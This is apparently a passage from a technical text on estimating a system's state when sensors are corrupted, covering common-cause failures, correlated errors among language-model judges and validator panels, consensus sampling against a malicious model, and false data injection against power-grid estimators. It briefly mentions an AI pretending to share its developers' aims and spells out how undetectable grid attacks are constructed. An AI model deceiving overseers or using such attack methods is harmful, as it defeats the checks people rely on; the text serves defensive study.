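A system can pass the rank test and still give wrong estimates because the model of its motion is wrong. Suppose the estimator assumes constant velocity, but the vehicle accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. Honest position sensors read 100, 111 and 124 metres in successive seconds, and honest velocity sensors read 10, 12 and 14 metres per second. Every sensor's readings are inconsistent with the model, so no state fits the data even if one sensor is assumed to be corrupted. A smaller modelling error may lead the estimator to reject honest sensors. The typical sign of a modelling error is that alarms coincide with certain manoeuvres rather than with a particular sensor. Raising the alarm threshold suppresses these alarms without correcting the model, and it lets larger attacks go undetected.

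An attack small enough to pass for noise may raise no alarm, and Shoukry and colleagues note that a smart attacker may exploit this. The estimate then has a small, persistent bias that only an independent measurement would reveal. The rank test does not expose this weakness, because a sensor's faintest response counts as much as its strongest. A designer should therefore also calculate how much the least informative set of remaining sensors would amplify the noise.

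Too short a time window lowers the number of attacked sensors the estimator can correct for. With one reading from each of the vehicle's sensors, the velocity estimate depends only on V1 and V2. If they disagree, the estimator cannot determine which is right without a second reading from the position sensors. When the window is too short, several states fit the data equally well, and the estimate may jump between them. The rank test will reveal this problem in advance if the designer stacks only as many time steps as the estimator will use. In the random system that Fawzi and colleagues tested, the relaxation needed more time steps as the number of attacked sensors rose.

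Software settings can also limit the size of attack an estimator can handle, even when the theory sets no limit. The commercial program that Shoukry and colleagues used for comparison needs a constant larger than any possible attack, and an attack that exceeds this constant can produce a wrong estimate. Tests with moderate false readings will not reveal this problem, so a designer should also try extremely large ones.

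## Choosing how many corrupted sensors to plan for

Every bound so far takes f as given. A rank test can confirm that a design would withstand one attacked sensor, but whether one is the right number to plan for depends on evidence about the sensors themselves. If more than f sensors are corrupted, the guarantee no longer applies.

The theorems allow the f corrupted sensors to collude, but a weakness that several sensors share can raise the number corrupted above f all at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

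### How a common cause limits redundancy

Suppose each of five sensors independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the reader takes the majority value. In the worst case all the wrong sensors agree, so the majority is wrong whenever at least three sensors are. The probability of that is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.86%. With eleven sensors it falls to about 0.03%.

If there is also a 2% chance of an event, such as a power surge, that makes every sensor wrong, the majority is wrong whenever the event happens and otherwise as often as before. For five sensors, the total chance of a wrong majority is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 2.8%.

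| Sensors | Wrong majority, independent failures only | Wrong majority, with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.8% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 2.3% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.03% |

If failures are independent, going from five sensors to eleven makes a wrong majority about 29 times less likely. With the surge as a common cause, adding those six sensors reduces the risk by little more than a quarter, and no number of sensors can bring it below the surge's 2% probability. Halving that probability to 1% reduces the risk more than adding six sensors does, and five sensors then give a wrong majority about 1.8% of the time.

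A designer who compares the sensors only in pairs could easily overlook the surge, because the correlation between two sensors' failures is only about 0.15 in this example (0 means no correlation, and 1 means they always fail together). Yet all five fail together about 1 time in 50. If they failed independently at the same individual rate, that would happen about 1 time in 44,000.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard.

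### Programs written separately

One remedy is to build each redundant component differently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. The method depends on the assumption that programs written independently will fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight versions failed together on two inputs. There were far more shared failures than independence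 would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

The students' programs failed on the same inputs because every team faced the same difficult problem, not because the students had copied from each other. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the faults and found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Others had made different errors that caused failures on the same inputs, because those inputs were hard to handle correctly.

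Proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stresses that the experiment examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Several versions may still be more reliable than one, but multiplying their failure rates can't establish how much more reliable they are.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the very low failure rates required of the most critical systems. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, so observing one such joint failure would take more than 11,000 years of testing on average.

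### Two sensors that outvoted a third

Maintenance can also introduce a common cause of sensor failure. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany stalled and crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors measuring its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, and the flight computers use the sensors to prevent that.

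The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in September 2010. Technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the sensors, and water got into two of them, according to AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010). The water froze at altitude and both sensors stuck at similar values, so the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working. The crew then slowed the aircraft to test its stall protection. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the blocked sensors had disabled this protection.

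The BEA blamed the accident partly on the sensors but mainly on the crew improvising the checks, which left them too busy to notice the problem. The Flight Safety Foundation adds that the crew were flying low for such a test and lacked training in check flights.

The vote worked as it should for f = 1, but a single rinse had corrupted two sensors. The accident also shows why it makes sense to plan for collusion even without an attacker. Two sensors that freeze during the same stretch of level flight will stick at nearly the same angle, so their false readings corroborate each other.

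### How often language models make the same mistake

Developers now use language models to check each other's work, much as engineers use redundant sensors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on one public leaderboard and 42% among 349 models on another, compared with 33% and 13% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if different companies had built them.

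A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A designer who grouped models by company would have counted them as independent.

Majority voting is less useful when the voters make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes alone could not show which one.

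In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if errors were independent.

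Kohli expresses this loss as a number of effective votes. If k judges have an average pairwise error correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and however many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Using only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.9 votes. Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with the majority is not always clearly wrong. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

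The number of effective votes is an average over many questions, so it cannot replace n in the 2f+1 rule. That rule depends on how many models can be wrong on the same question. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations do not determine this number. The table below illustrates this with two panels of three judges answering four questions.

| Question | Judges in panel A who are wrong | Judges in panel B who are wrong |
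|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 3 | None |

In both panels, every judge is wrong on half the questions, and every pair of judges is wrong together on exactly one question in four, as they would be if their errors were independent. Yet the majority is wrong on one question in panel A and on three in panel B. If the judges must be unanimous, panel A is more dangerous, because all three of its judges are wrong on question 1.

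Chen also measured how often every model fails at once. Sixty-seven models from 21 providers, including the strongest public models of mid-2026, answered 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate their pairwise correlations predicted. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Voting could not have solved these problems, because no model gave the right answer. Models all failed on 12.7% of graduate-level science questions when they had to write out their answers instead of choosing from a list.

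### Accuracy or diversity

Choosing models from different families does reduce the correlation between their errors, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

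p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

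Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, partly by reading each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity. With one method of reading these judgements, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A designer who picks a less accurate model for diversity may therefore end up with more shared errors.

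The same researchers found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them, but both also accept the true claim in only six of those ten. The test then shows a shared error rate of at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%. It misses the other four shared errors because at least one model rejects the true claim, so a low score doesn't prove that the models' errors are independent.

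### Byzantine architectures for AI models

Several researchers have suggested applying the bounds directly to groups of AI models. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes running 3f+1 AI modules in parallel and acting only on outputs that a quorum approves. Tolerating one faulty module takes four modules, which may run different algorithms trained on different data. Three would be enough if one trusted voter collected the outputs.

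In one of their examples, four of a self-driving car's five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. That is right if the lone module is faulty. But if the four share a weakness in recognising people in unusual positions, the majority vote overrules the only module that is right. Braking for a plastic bag also does much less harm than hitting a person, so majority voting is a poor rule for this decision even if failures are independent.

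deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge the underlying problem. They write that the guarantee is void if one design flaw can affect more than f modules, and that modules trained on the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. They point to the Space Shuttle, where four primary computers ran the same software and a fifth ran a separately written backup. As Knight and Leveson's experiment showed, separate authorship is no proof that the backup will survive whatever defeats the other four.

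### Consensus sampling

Kalai (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, addresses harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a hidden weakness in a computer program. The method compares the probabilities that different models assign to the same output. With two models, it can work as follows:

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it generate an output.
2. Look up how likely each model was to generate that output.
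3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the lower of the two likelihoods divided by their average.
4. If the output is rejected, try again, up to R times in total, and then give no answer.

On each attempt, the probability of returning a given output is the lower of the probabilities the two models assign to it. So over R attempts, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the safer model's chance of producing one. If R is 10 and the safer model would insert a hidden weakness once in a billion times, the combined system does so at most once in 100 million times, however malicious the other model is. If even the safer model misbehaves 5% of the time, the limit is 50%, which is too high to be much use. Kalai makes the same point about harms that today's models cause fairly often.

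The drawback is that the system sometimes gives no answer. If the two models' distributions overlap by 20%, ten attempts all fail about 11% of the time, and if they don't overlap at all, the system never answers. Kalai describes a general version for more models that tolerates an attacker who controls fewer than half of them. This version also depends on a limit on f, and it fails if the same poisoned training data has corrupted most of the models. Kalai says he doesn't know how to obtain the good models.

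### What counting votes can guarantee

The bounds assume that honest components report the truth. But an AI model can follow every rule of a voting protocol, sign its messages and never send conflicting ones, yet still approve something harmful. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) studies panels of AI models, called validators, that approve changes to computer systems, and proves two limits on what such a panel can guarantee.

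Counting votes cannot by itself guarantee a correct result, and one proof of this uses the two-worlds argument. The argument applies to any rule that looks only at who voted and how, and that approves a proposal for at least one pattern of votes. In one world, the proposal is safe and the validators vote in that pattern. In the other, the proposal is harmful, but the validators share a misconception and vote the same way. The rule receives the same votes in both worlds, so it approves the harmful proposal too. A guarantee requires something more, such as a limit on how many validators share an error, a trusted check, or independent evidence about the proposal.

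The other proof generalizes the lower bound from the sensor calculation. Suppose some event makes a group of validators all approve the same harmful proposal, and the group is large enough to pass it alone. The probability that a harmful proposal passes is then at least the probability of that event. Adding more copies of the same model does not lower this bound.

He and Yu then work out how many approvals a panel should require if its shared errors do have a limit. Let f be the number of validators that an attacker may control. Let e be the largest number of the others that may wrongly approve the same bad proposal, and u the largest number that may fail to approve a good one. A panel of n validators that requires q approvals must meet three conditions:

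- q > f + e, so that a bad proposal cannot collect enough approvals.
- 2q − n > f, so that two conflicting proposals cannot both pass.
- q ≤ n − f − u, so that a good proposal can pass without help from the attacker's validators.

If e and u are both zero, the conditions reduce to the familiar n > 3f. He and Yu illustrate the effect of shared errors with invented numbers for two panels of seven validators, one of which an attacker may control.

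| Panel | e | u | Lowest safe q | Highest workable q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of one model | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Models from three families | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

No threshold works for the seven copies, because safety requires all seven approvals but the panel can count on only four. The mixed panel works if it requires exactly five approvals.

To address shared errors, He and Yu count diversity only where tests show that it lowers e or u. Using models from different companies is not enough, since they may share training data, documents or tools. Their other paper, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), offers evidence that a well-chosen panel can help. In 500 test scenarios, AI agents proposed changes to databases, access rights and other infrastructure. A single AI validator approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while a panel of different models with different roles, some of which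 could veto a change, approved 0.3%. The panel's approval rule accounted for measured correlations between the validators.

These figures leave out ambiguous scenarios, where shared misjudgements may well be most common. The panel also differed from the single validator in several ways, so the drop from 18.5% to 0.3% cannot be attributed to diversity alone. Chen's results do support the general claim, since a group of models with weakly correlated errors did better than a group of similar quality whose errors were highly correlated.

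### A procedure for setting f

A designer can turn all this into a choice of f by counting causes of failure instead of devices:

1. **List the shared causes.** For physical sensors these include the supplier, software, power supply, location, calibration and maintenance. For AI models they include the base model, training data, instructions, retrieved documents and tools, and the difficulty of the task itself.
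2. **Group the sensors by cause.** Put two sensors in the same group if any one cause on the list could corrupt both, and merge groups that overlap.
3. **Count each group as one sensor.** From here on, n is the number of groups and f is the number of groups that may fail at the same time.
4. **Test the grouping.** Look for errors that sensors in different groups share, and merge the groups if there are any.
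5. **Choose f.** It should be large enough that the chance of more than f groups failing before anyone can repair them is acceptable.

Dung and Mai provide a model for the first step. They compared seven AI safety techniques with seven general conditions in which such techniques may fail, such as when an AI system learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions, although some overlap less than others.

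Suppose a cold store has nine thermometers. Five run the same software, two others share a power supply, and the last two have nothing in common with each other or the rest. A majority vote among all nine should tolerate four corrupted thermometers, but a single software fault can corrupt five. Grouping the thermometers by what they share gives four groups, and a reader who takes one value from each can still find the right temperature if any one group fails. However, if the same technician calibrates all nine against one faulty reference, there is only one group, and nobody can detect the error from the readings. The three angle-of-attack sensors in the Perpignan accident also formed a single group if the rinse could have reached all of them.

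The rule also works for sensors that measure different quantities. In the rank test, the designer removes groups instead of individual sensors and checks that the remaining sensors still determine the state, whichever 2f groups are removed. The vehicle with three position and two velocity sensors can correct one attacked sensor. But if two of its position sensors are satellite receivers that one jammer can corrupt, they form a single group. Removing that group and the third position sensor leaves no sensor that measures position, so the vehicle can no longer correct every failure of a single group.

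For AI validators, the fourth step means giving the whole panel tasks with known answers and recording the largest number of validators that approve the same wrong answer. The designer then adds that number to f, as He and Yu do. This requires many tests. If 300 tests turn up no shared failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests. He and Yu recommend repeating the measurement after any change to a model, its instructions or its tools, and at least every 30 days.

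The fifth step depends on how soon someone will notice and repair a failure. Suppose there are five groups, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing between inspections. The chance that more than one fails is about 0.1%, and the chance that more than two fail is about 0.001%, so planning for f = 2 instead of f = 1 reduces the risk by a factor of about 100. But if a remaining cause has a 0.1% chance of corrupting all five groups at once, the total risk only falls from about 0.2% to 0.1%. The designer would then gain more by removing that cause, or by adding a measurement it cannot affect, than by planning for a larger f.

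These probabilities describe accidents. If an attacker or a trained agent may search for shared weaknesses, the designer should assume that any cause it can trigger will occur, however rarely that cause occurs by chance.

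## What is lost when half or more of the sensors are corrupted

An attacker may control half or more of the sensors, however carefully the designer chose f. No procedure can then guarantee a single correct answer, even if every sensor measures the whole state. A weaker guarantee may still be possible, either of detecting that something is wrong or of narrowing the possibilities to a list that includes the correct answer.

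### Why the single answer fails

Suppose four sensors measure a constant whose true value is 5, and an attacker makes two of them report 9. The readings 5, 5, 9 and 9 fit a true value of 5 or 9 equally well, with two corrupted sensors in either case. No choice of sensors can prevent this, because correction requires 2f-sparse observability, which is impossible once f reaches half of n.

If the attacker controls more than half the sensors, the false answer can look better than the true one. Suppose the true value is 5 and three of five sensors are corrupted. The readings may be 5, 5, 9, 9 and 9. A majority vote returns 9. So does a search for the fewest corrupted sensors, because 9 requires only two and 5 requires three. Tan and colleagues warn of the same problem when sensors vote on separate parts of a state, since the attacker may have invented the candidate with the most votes. If three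 sensors may be corrupted, the greater support for 9 is therefore not a reason to prefer it, because a competent attacker would make the corrupted sensors agree.

Even the best designs can't determine a single state once half of their sensors are corrupted, and many systems lose this ability sooner. The vehicle with three position sensors and two velocity sensors loses it when two of the five are corrupted.

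### Detection down to the last honest sensor

Detection remains possible with many more corrupted sensors, because it requires only f-sparse observability. If five sensors measure the same constant and four report the same false value, the uncorrupted sensor's reading will still differ from theirs. This works only if the uncorrupted sensor measures the whole state, which a velocity sensor does not.

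The alarm gives little guidance to whoever is reading the sensors, because readings of 5, 9, 9, 9 and 9 could mean that an attacker controls four sensors or that one sensor has broken.

### A list that contains the truth

A list of candidate states is more informative than an alarm. If at most f of the n sensors are corrupted, the estimator can build this list by checking every set of n−f sensors and recording each state that fits all the readings in a set. At least one set contains only uncorrupted sensors, so the list always includes the true state.

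When all the sensors measure one constant exactly, the list cannot be long. Each candidate needs the support of at least n−f sensors, and no sensor can support two candidates. There are therefore at most n/(n−f) candidates, rounded down. For 12 sensors, this gives:

| Corrupted sensors allowed for (f) | Honest share | Most candidates possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7/12 | 1 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 3 |
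| 9 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 11 | 1/12 | 12 |

In the last row, every reading may be a candidate, so the reader learns only that one of the sensors is right.

When sensors measure different quantities, false values for separate parts of the state can combine into more candidate states. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) simulated a vehicle on a plane with eight sensors, two each for x-position, y-position, x-velocity and y-velocity. All four true values started at 1. The attacker controlled one sensor each for x-position, x-velocity and y-position, and made them report the movements of an imaginary vehicle for which these three values each started at 2.

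The estimator found four possible starting states. Along the x axis, position and velocity were either both 1 or both 2. Along the y axis, the position was either 1 or 2, and the velocity was 1 in all four. Each state implied exactly three corrupted sensors, so the estimator could not choose between them.

The controller did not have to choose among the four candidates, because at each step it used the command closest to the intended one that was safe for all of them. Both the real vehicle and the imaginary one stayed inside the permitted square, and the controller changed the intended commands only when necessary. This method fails when no command is safe for every candidate, for example when one has to brake to stay safe and another has to accelerate.

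A designer who wants a guarantee before any readings arrive has to rely on quantities that the attacker cannot make ambiguous. For the same vehicle with one corrupted sensor, the theorem of Tan and colleagues guarantees that the controller can enforce a speed limit. It does not guarantee that the controller can keep the vehicle inside a boundary, because one corrupted sensor can make its position ambiguous.

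### List-decodable learning

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, proved that a short list is also possible for large, noisy data sets. They considered how to estimate a property of a distribution, such as its mean, when a fraction α of the data points are honest samples from it. The rest can be anything, including points chosen by an adversary who has seen the honest ones.

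If α is one half, the false points may have the same distribution as the honest ones but shifted by a large distance. Nothing in the data then shows which half is real, but a list of the two halves' means would include the right one. A problem is list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be within a chosen error of the truth. The name comes from coding theory, where a list decoder returns several possible messages when there are too many errors to identify one.

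False points close to the honest ones can bias the answer only slightly, and the algorithm can separate distant ones into their own groups. A false group can pass as the honest group only if it has about as many points. The list therefore stays short, since there is room for only about 1/α groups in total.

The theorem allows a list of at most 1/((1−ε)α) candidates, rounded down, where the user chooses ε to be at most 1/2. A smaller ε brings this maximum closer to 1/α but raises the error bound, which is proportional to 1/√ε. For mean estimation, the bound is also proportional to the spread of the honest data and to √(log(2/α)/α). The table uses ε = 0.1.

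| Honest fraction (α) | Most candidates | Error limit compared with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.1 | 11 | 3.3 times |
| 0.01 | 111 | 14 times |

As the honest fraction α falls, the list of candidate estimates gets longer, and even the best candidate may be less accurate. If α is at least 0.51, one candidate is enough.

These results also require the honest points to have a limited spread and to be numerous enough for the statistics to work, so the theorem is little help to someone with five sensors. It is also uninformative for some tasks. When Charikar and colleagues applied their general bound to a simple classification problem, it allowed about as much error as a classifier that ignores the data would make. Even with a good list, identifying the right candidate requires outside information, such as a few data points known to be genuine.

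### A claim of recovery beyond one half

In *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, Wei Liu argues that the established limit is too conservative, and that f attacks can be corrected whenever the system is f-sparse observable, even if f is more than half of n.

The argument starts with a theorem about the list of states found by discarding each possible set of f sensors in turn and computing a state from the rest. One of the discarded sets contains all the corrupted sensors, so the list includes the true state. The theorem is right, but it does not establish correction, which by the paper's definition requires a single function that returns the true state whatever the attack. In one of the paper's examples, two of three sensors are corrupted and the list is (1, 2), (4, 2) and (3, 2). The first state is true, but nothing in the readings shows it. Wei Liu concedes that the true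 state cannot be identified if it appears on the list only once.

Wei Liu also objects that the older proof, by Fawzi and colleagues, allows for 2f attacked sensors although the attacker controls the same f sensors throughout. But the proof compares two possible cases, each with its own fixed set of at most f attacked sensors. Together the two sets can contain up to 2f sensors, and the proof has to allow for both because whoever reads the sensors doesn't know which case is real.

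Wei Liu's main method finds the true state on the list by discarding f+1 sensors at a time and looking for a value that recurs. The true state appears at least n−f times, once for each honest sensor discarded along with the f corrupted ones. The method requires the system to stay observable after losing any f+1 sensors.

Wei Liu tested the method on a system with four state variables and six sensors, four of them corrupted. Two corrupted sensors had nearly constant errors of about 2,000 and 3,000, and the errors on the other two oscillated out of step with each other. Two of the six computed states were identical and correct, and the other four all differed, so the method found the true state.

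This success depends on the corrupted sensors not agreeing on a false value, as the example of four sensors measuring a constant of 5 shows. With f = 2, the method discards three sensors at a time, so each candidate is one sensor's reading. If the corrupted sensors report 9 and 12, the candidates are 5, 5, 9 and 12, and only 5 appears more than once. If both report 9, the candidates are 5, 5, 9 and 9, which is a tie. If a fifth sensor also falsely reports 9, then 9 appears more often than 5.

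A second method in the paper follows each candidate over time and rejects those that break the laws of motion. It recovered the state with five of the six sensors corrupted, but again the false signals were unrelated to one another. Corrupted sensors that steadily report 9 for a constant would also pass this check.

Wei Liu proves that the main method fails if the attacker can make a false value recur n−f times, but calls this "very hard" because the attacker must know the system's equations and calculate suitable signals. An attacker who knows the equations can do something simpler: simulate one false state and have every corrupted sensor report what that state would produce, as the attacker did in Tan and colleagues' vehicle simulation. In Wei Liu's six-sensor system, each sensor can determine the state by itself, so each of the six candidates comes from a single sensor. If the four corrupted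 sensors had all followed one simulated false state, that state would have appeared four times and the true one only twice.

The new result is consistent with the older theorem because the theorem covers every possible attack, while Wei Liu's method works when the corrupted sensors are not coordinated. The method could be useful against ordinary faults, since sensors that break separately will rarely give similar false values. But a common cause can produce similar errors, as when two angle-of-attack sensors froze at similar values before the Perpignan accident.

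### False data injection in power grids

An attacker may need to corrupt far fewer than half of the sensors if only a few of them respond to each part of the state. Power grids are a well-studied example. A control centre estimates the voltage angle at each bus, a junction where lines meet, from meters that measure power flow. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed how an attacker can change these estimates without setting off the usual alarm.

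They use a simplified linear model of the grid:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of angles and e is ordinary measurement error. The matrix H has one row for each meter and depends on how the grid is connected. The control centre uses least squares to find the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, the gap between the actual readings and those the estimate predicts. If the residual is too large, the centre concludes that some readings are bad.

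The attacker chooses an error c to introduce into the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. Since Hc is exactly how the readings would change if the angles really changed by c, the new estimate is x̂ + c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the same as before. If the original readings passed the check, the false ones will pass too, however large c is.

Suppose a small grid has two unknown angles, x₁ and x₂. Meter 1 measures x₁, meter 2 measures x₂, and meter 3 measures x₁ − x₂. The true angles are 10 and 4, and meter 1 reads 0.3 too high. The attacker wants to raise the estimate of x₁ by 5, so c = (5, 0) and Hc = (5, 0, 5).

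| Attack | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimated x₁ and x₂ | Gap at each meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 4 | 6 | 10.2 and 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Add 5 to meter 1 only | 15.3 | 4 | 6 | 13.5 and 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Add 5 to meters 1 and 3 | 15.3 | 4 | 11 | 15.2 and 4.1 | 0.1 |

Changing one meter makes the gaps 18 times as large, but changing two in the right proportion leaves them unchanged, so the control centre accepts an angle of 15.2 instead of 10.2.

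An attacker who controlled any two of these three meters could carry out some undetectable attack. Liu and colleagues proved that, with d unknown angles, such an attack always exists if the attacker controls more than n − d of the n meters. Fewer than d honest meters then remain, which is too few to determine the d angles.

An attacker who can choose which meters to corrupt may need far fewer than half of them. Four meters were enough for a perfectly hidden attack in all five standard test grids that Liu and colleagues examined, although *Sparsity in control problems* cautions that such an attack may be impossible for someone who controls only a few sensors. The grids ranged from 9 to 300 buses, and the largest had 1,122 meters. An ordinary PC found an attack on the largest grid in about a tenth of a second. Four meters were enough because each meter responds only to angles at nearby buses,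 and some angles affect just four meters.

Because of these four-meter attacks, no procedure that uses a single set of readings can guarantee detecting every attack on four meters, or correcting every attack on two, even if the other 1,120 are uncorrupted.

Changing a particular angle by a chosen amount usually requires corrupting more meters. The median was about 10, and no angle in the 300-bus grid needed more than 27 if the attacker was willing to disturb other estimates. Changing ten chosen angles in that grid took between 55 and 140 meters, or about 5% to 12% of the total.

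All these attacks require the attacker to know H, which describes the grid in detail. H changes whenever operators switch equipment in or out, and normally only control centres know it. Many of the meters are in protected substations, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong even when the residual is small. The linear model is also less accurate for large grids. For these reasons, Liu and colleagues concluded that their attacks posed no immediate threat to real grids. In their simulations, an attacker who controlled randomly selected meters needed 30% to 70% of the grid's meters for a reasonable chance of success.

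## Protecting a few measurements

Adding sensors stops helping once an attacker can corrupt most of them. A designer can instead make a few measurements impossible for the attacker to alter, and tell whoever reads the sensors which ones they are. Otherwise, the protected measurements are of little use because they can't be distinguished from the false ones.

Suppose the designer of the vehicle with three position and two velocity sensors protects position sensor P1. If P1 reads 100 metres and then 110 metres a second later, the vehicle started at 100 metres and is moving at 10 metres per second, whatever the other four sensors report. Without protection, the five sensors can correct an attack on only one of them. Protecting velocity sensor V1 instead would not raise that limit, because velocity readings never reveal a position offset.

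In the two-worlds argument, the attacker cannot alter a protected sensor in either world, so two states can look the same only if every protected sensor would read the same in both. The system can therefore recover the state despite f corrupted sensors exactly when any two different states produce different readings on at least one protected sensor or on more than 2f unprotected ones. If the protected sensors determine the state by themselves, the system can recover it even when the attacker controls all the others.

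A protected sensor can still be inaccurate. Suppose P1, which is protected, is accurate to 5 metres, and P2, which is unprotected, to half a metre. A system might use P2's reading whenever it is within 5 metres of P1's. If the vehicle is at 95 and P1 reads 100, an attacker can make P2 report 105, and the system's estimate will be wrong by 10 metres. Using P1 alone would have limited the error to 5 metres.

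### Choosing which meters to protect

Bobba and colleagues (2010) proved in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that a power grid operator can detect all false data injection attacks if and only if a set of "basic measurements" is protected. A basic set has one meter for each unknown voltage angle, and those meters alone determine every angle.

To shift the estimated angles by c unnoticed, the attacker has to add Hc to the readings, so Hc must be zero on every protected meter. If those meters determine all the angles, only c = 0 meets this condition. Otherwise, a nonzero c also meets it, and the attacker can add Hc to the readings of the remaining meters.

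Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, extended the result to part of the state. Protecting a set of meters defends particular angles exactly when those meters determine those angles. In the small grid where meter 1 measures x₁, meter 2 measures x₂ and meter 3 measures x₁ − x₂, this gives:

| Protected meters | What the attacker can still change unnoticed |
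|---|---|
| None | Both angles |
| Meter 1 | x₂ |
| Meter 3 | Both angles, but only by the same amount |
| Any two | Nothing |

Full protection is expensive. Bi and Zhang estimate that a basic set for a large grid can include up to several hundred meters, each of which may need guards, video monitoring or tamper-proof communications. The 300-bus test grid would need about 300 of its 1,122 meters protected, although an attacker may need to corrupt only four. An operator who secures meters in a poor order may spend heavily and still leave most of the angles exposed. Bi and Zhang therefore recommend starting with the buses where a falsified angle would do the most harm.

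Choosing a basic set for the whole grid is quick, because standard row reduction finds enough independent rows of H. But finding the fewest meters that defend only some of the angles is NP-hard. Bi and Zhang treat this second problem as finding a tree on the map of the grid. The tree must connect the critical buses to the reference bus, whose angle is zero by definition, and each line in the tree needs its own protected meter. That meter can be on the line or can measure the power injected at one end. If it measures injected power, the tree must also include all the neighbouring buses, because they affect the reading. In a 14-bus test grid, defending two buses took eight protected meters, compared with 13 for the whole grid.

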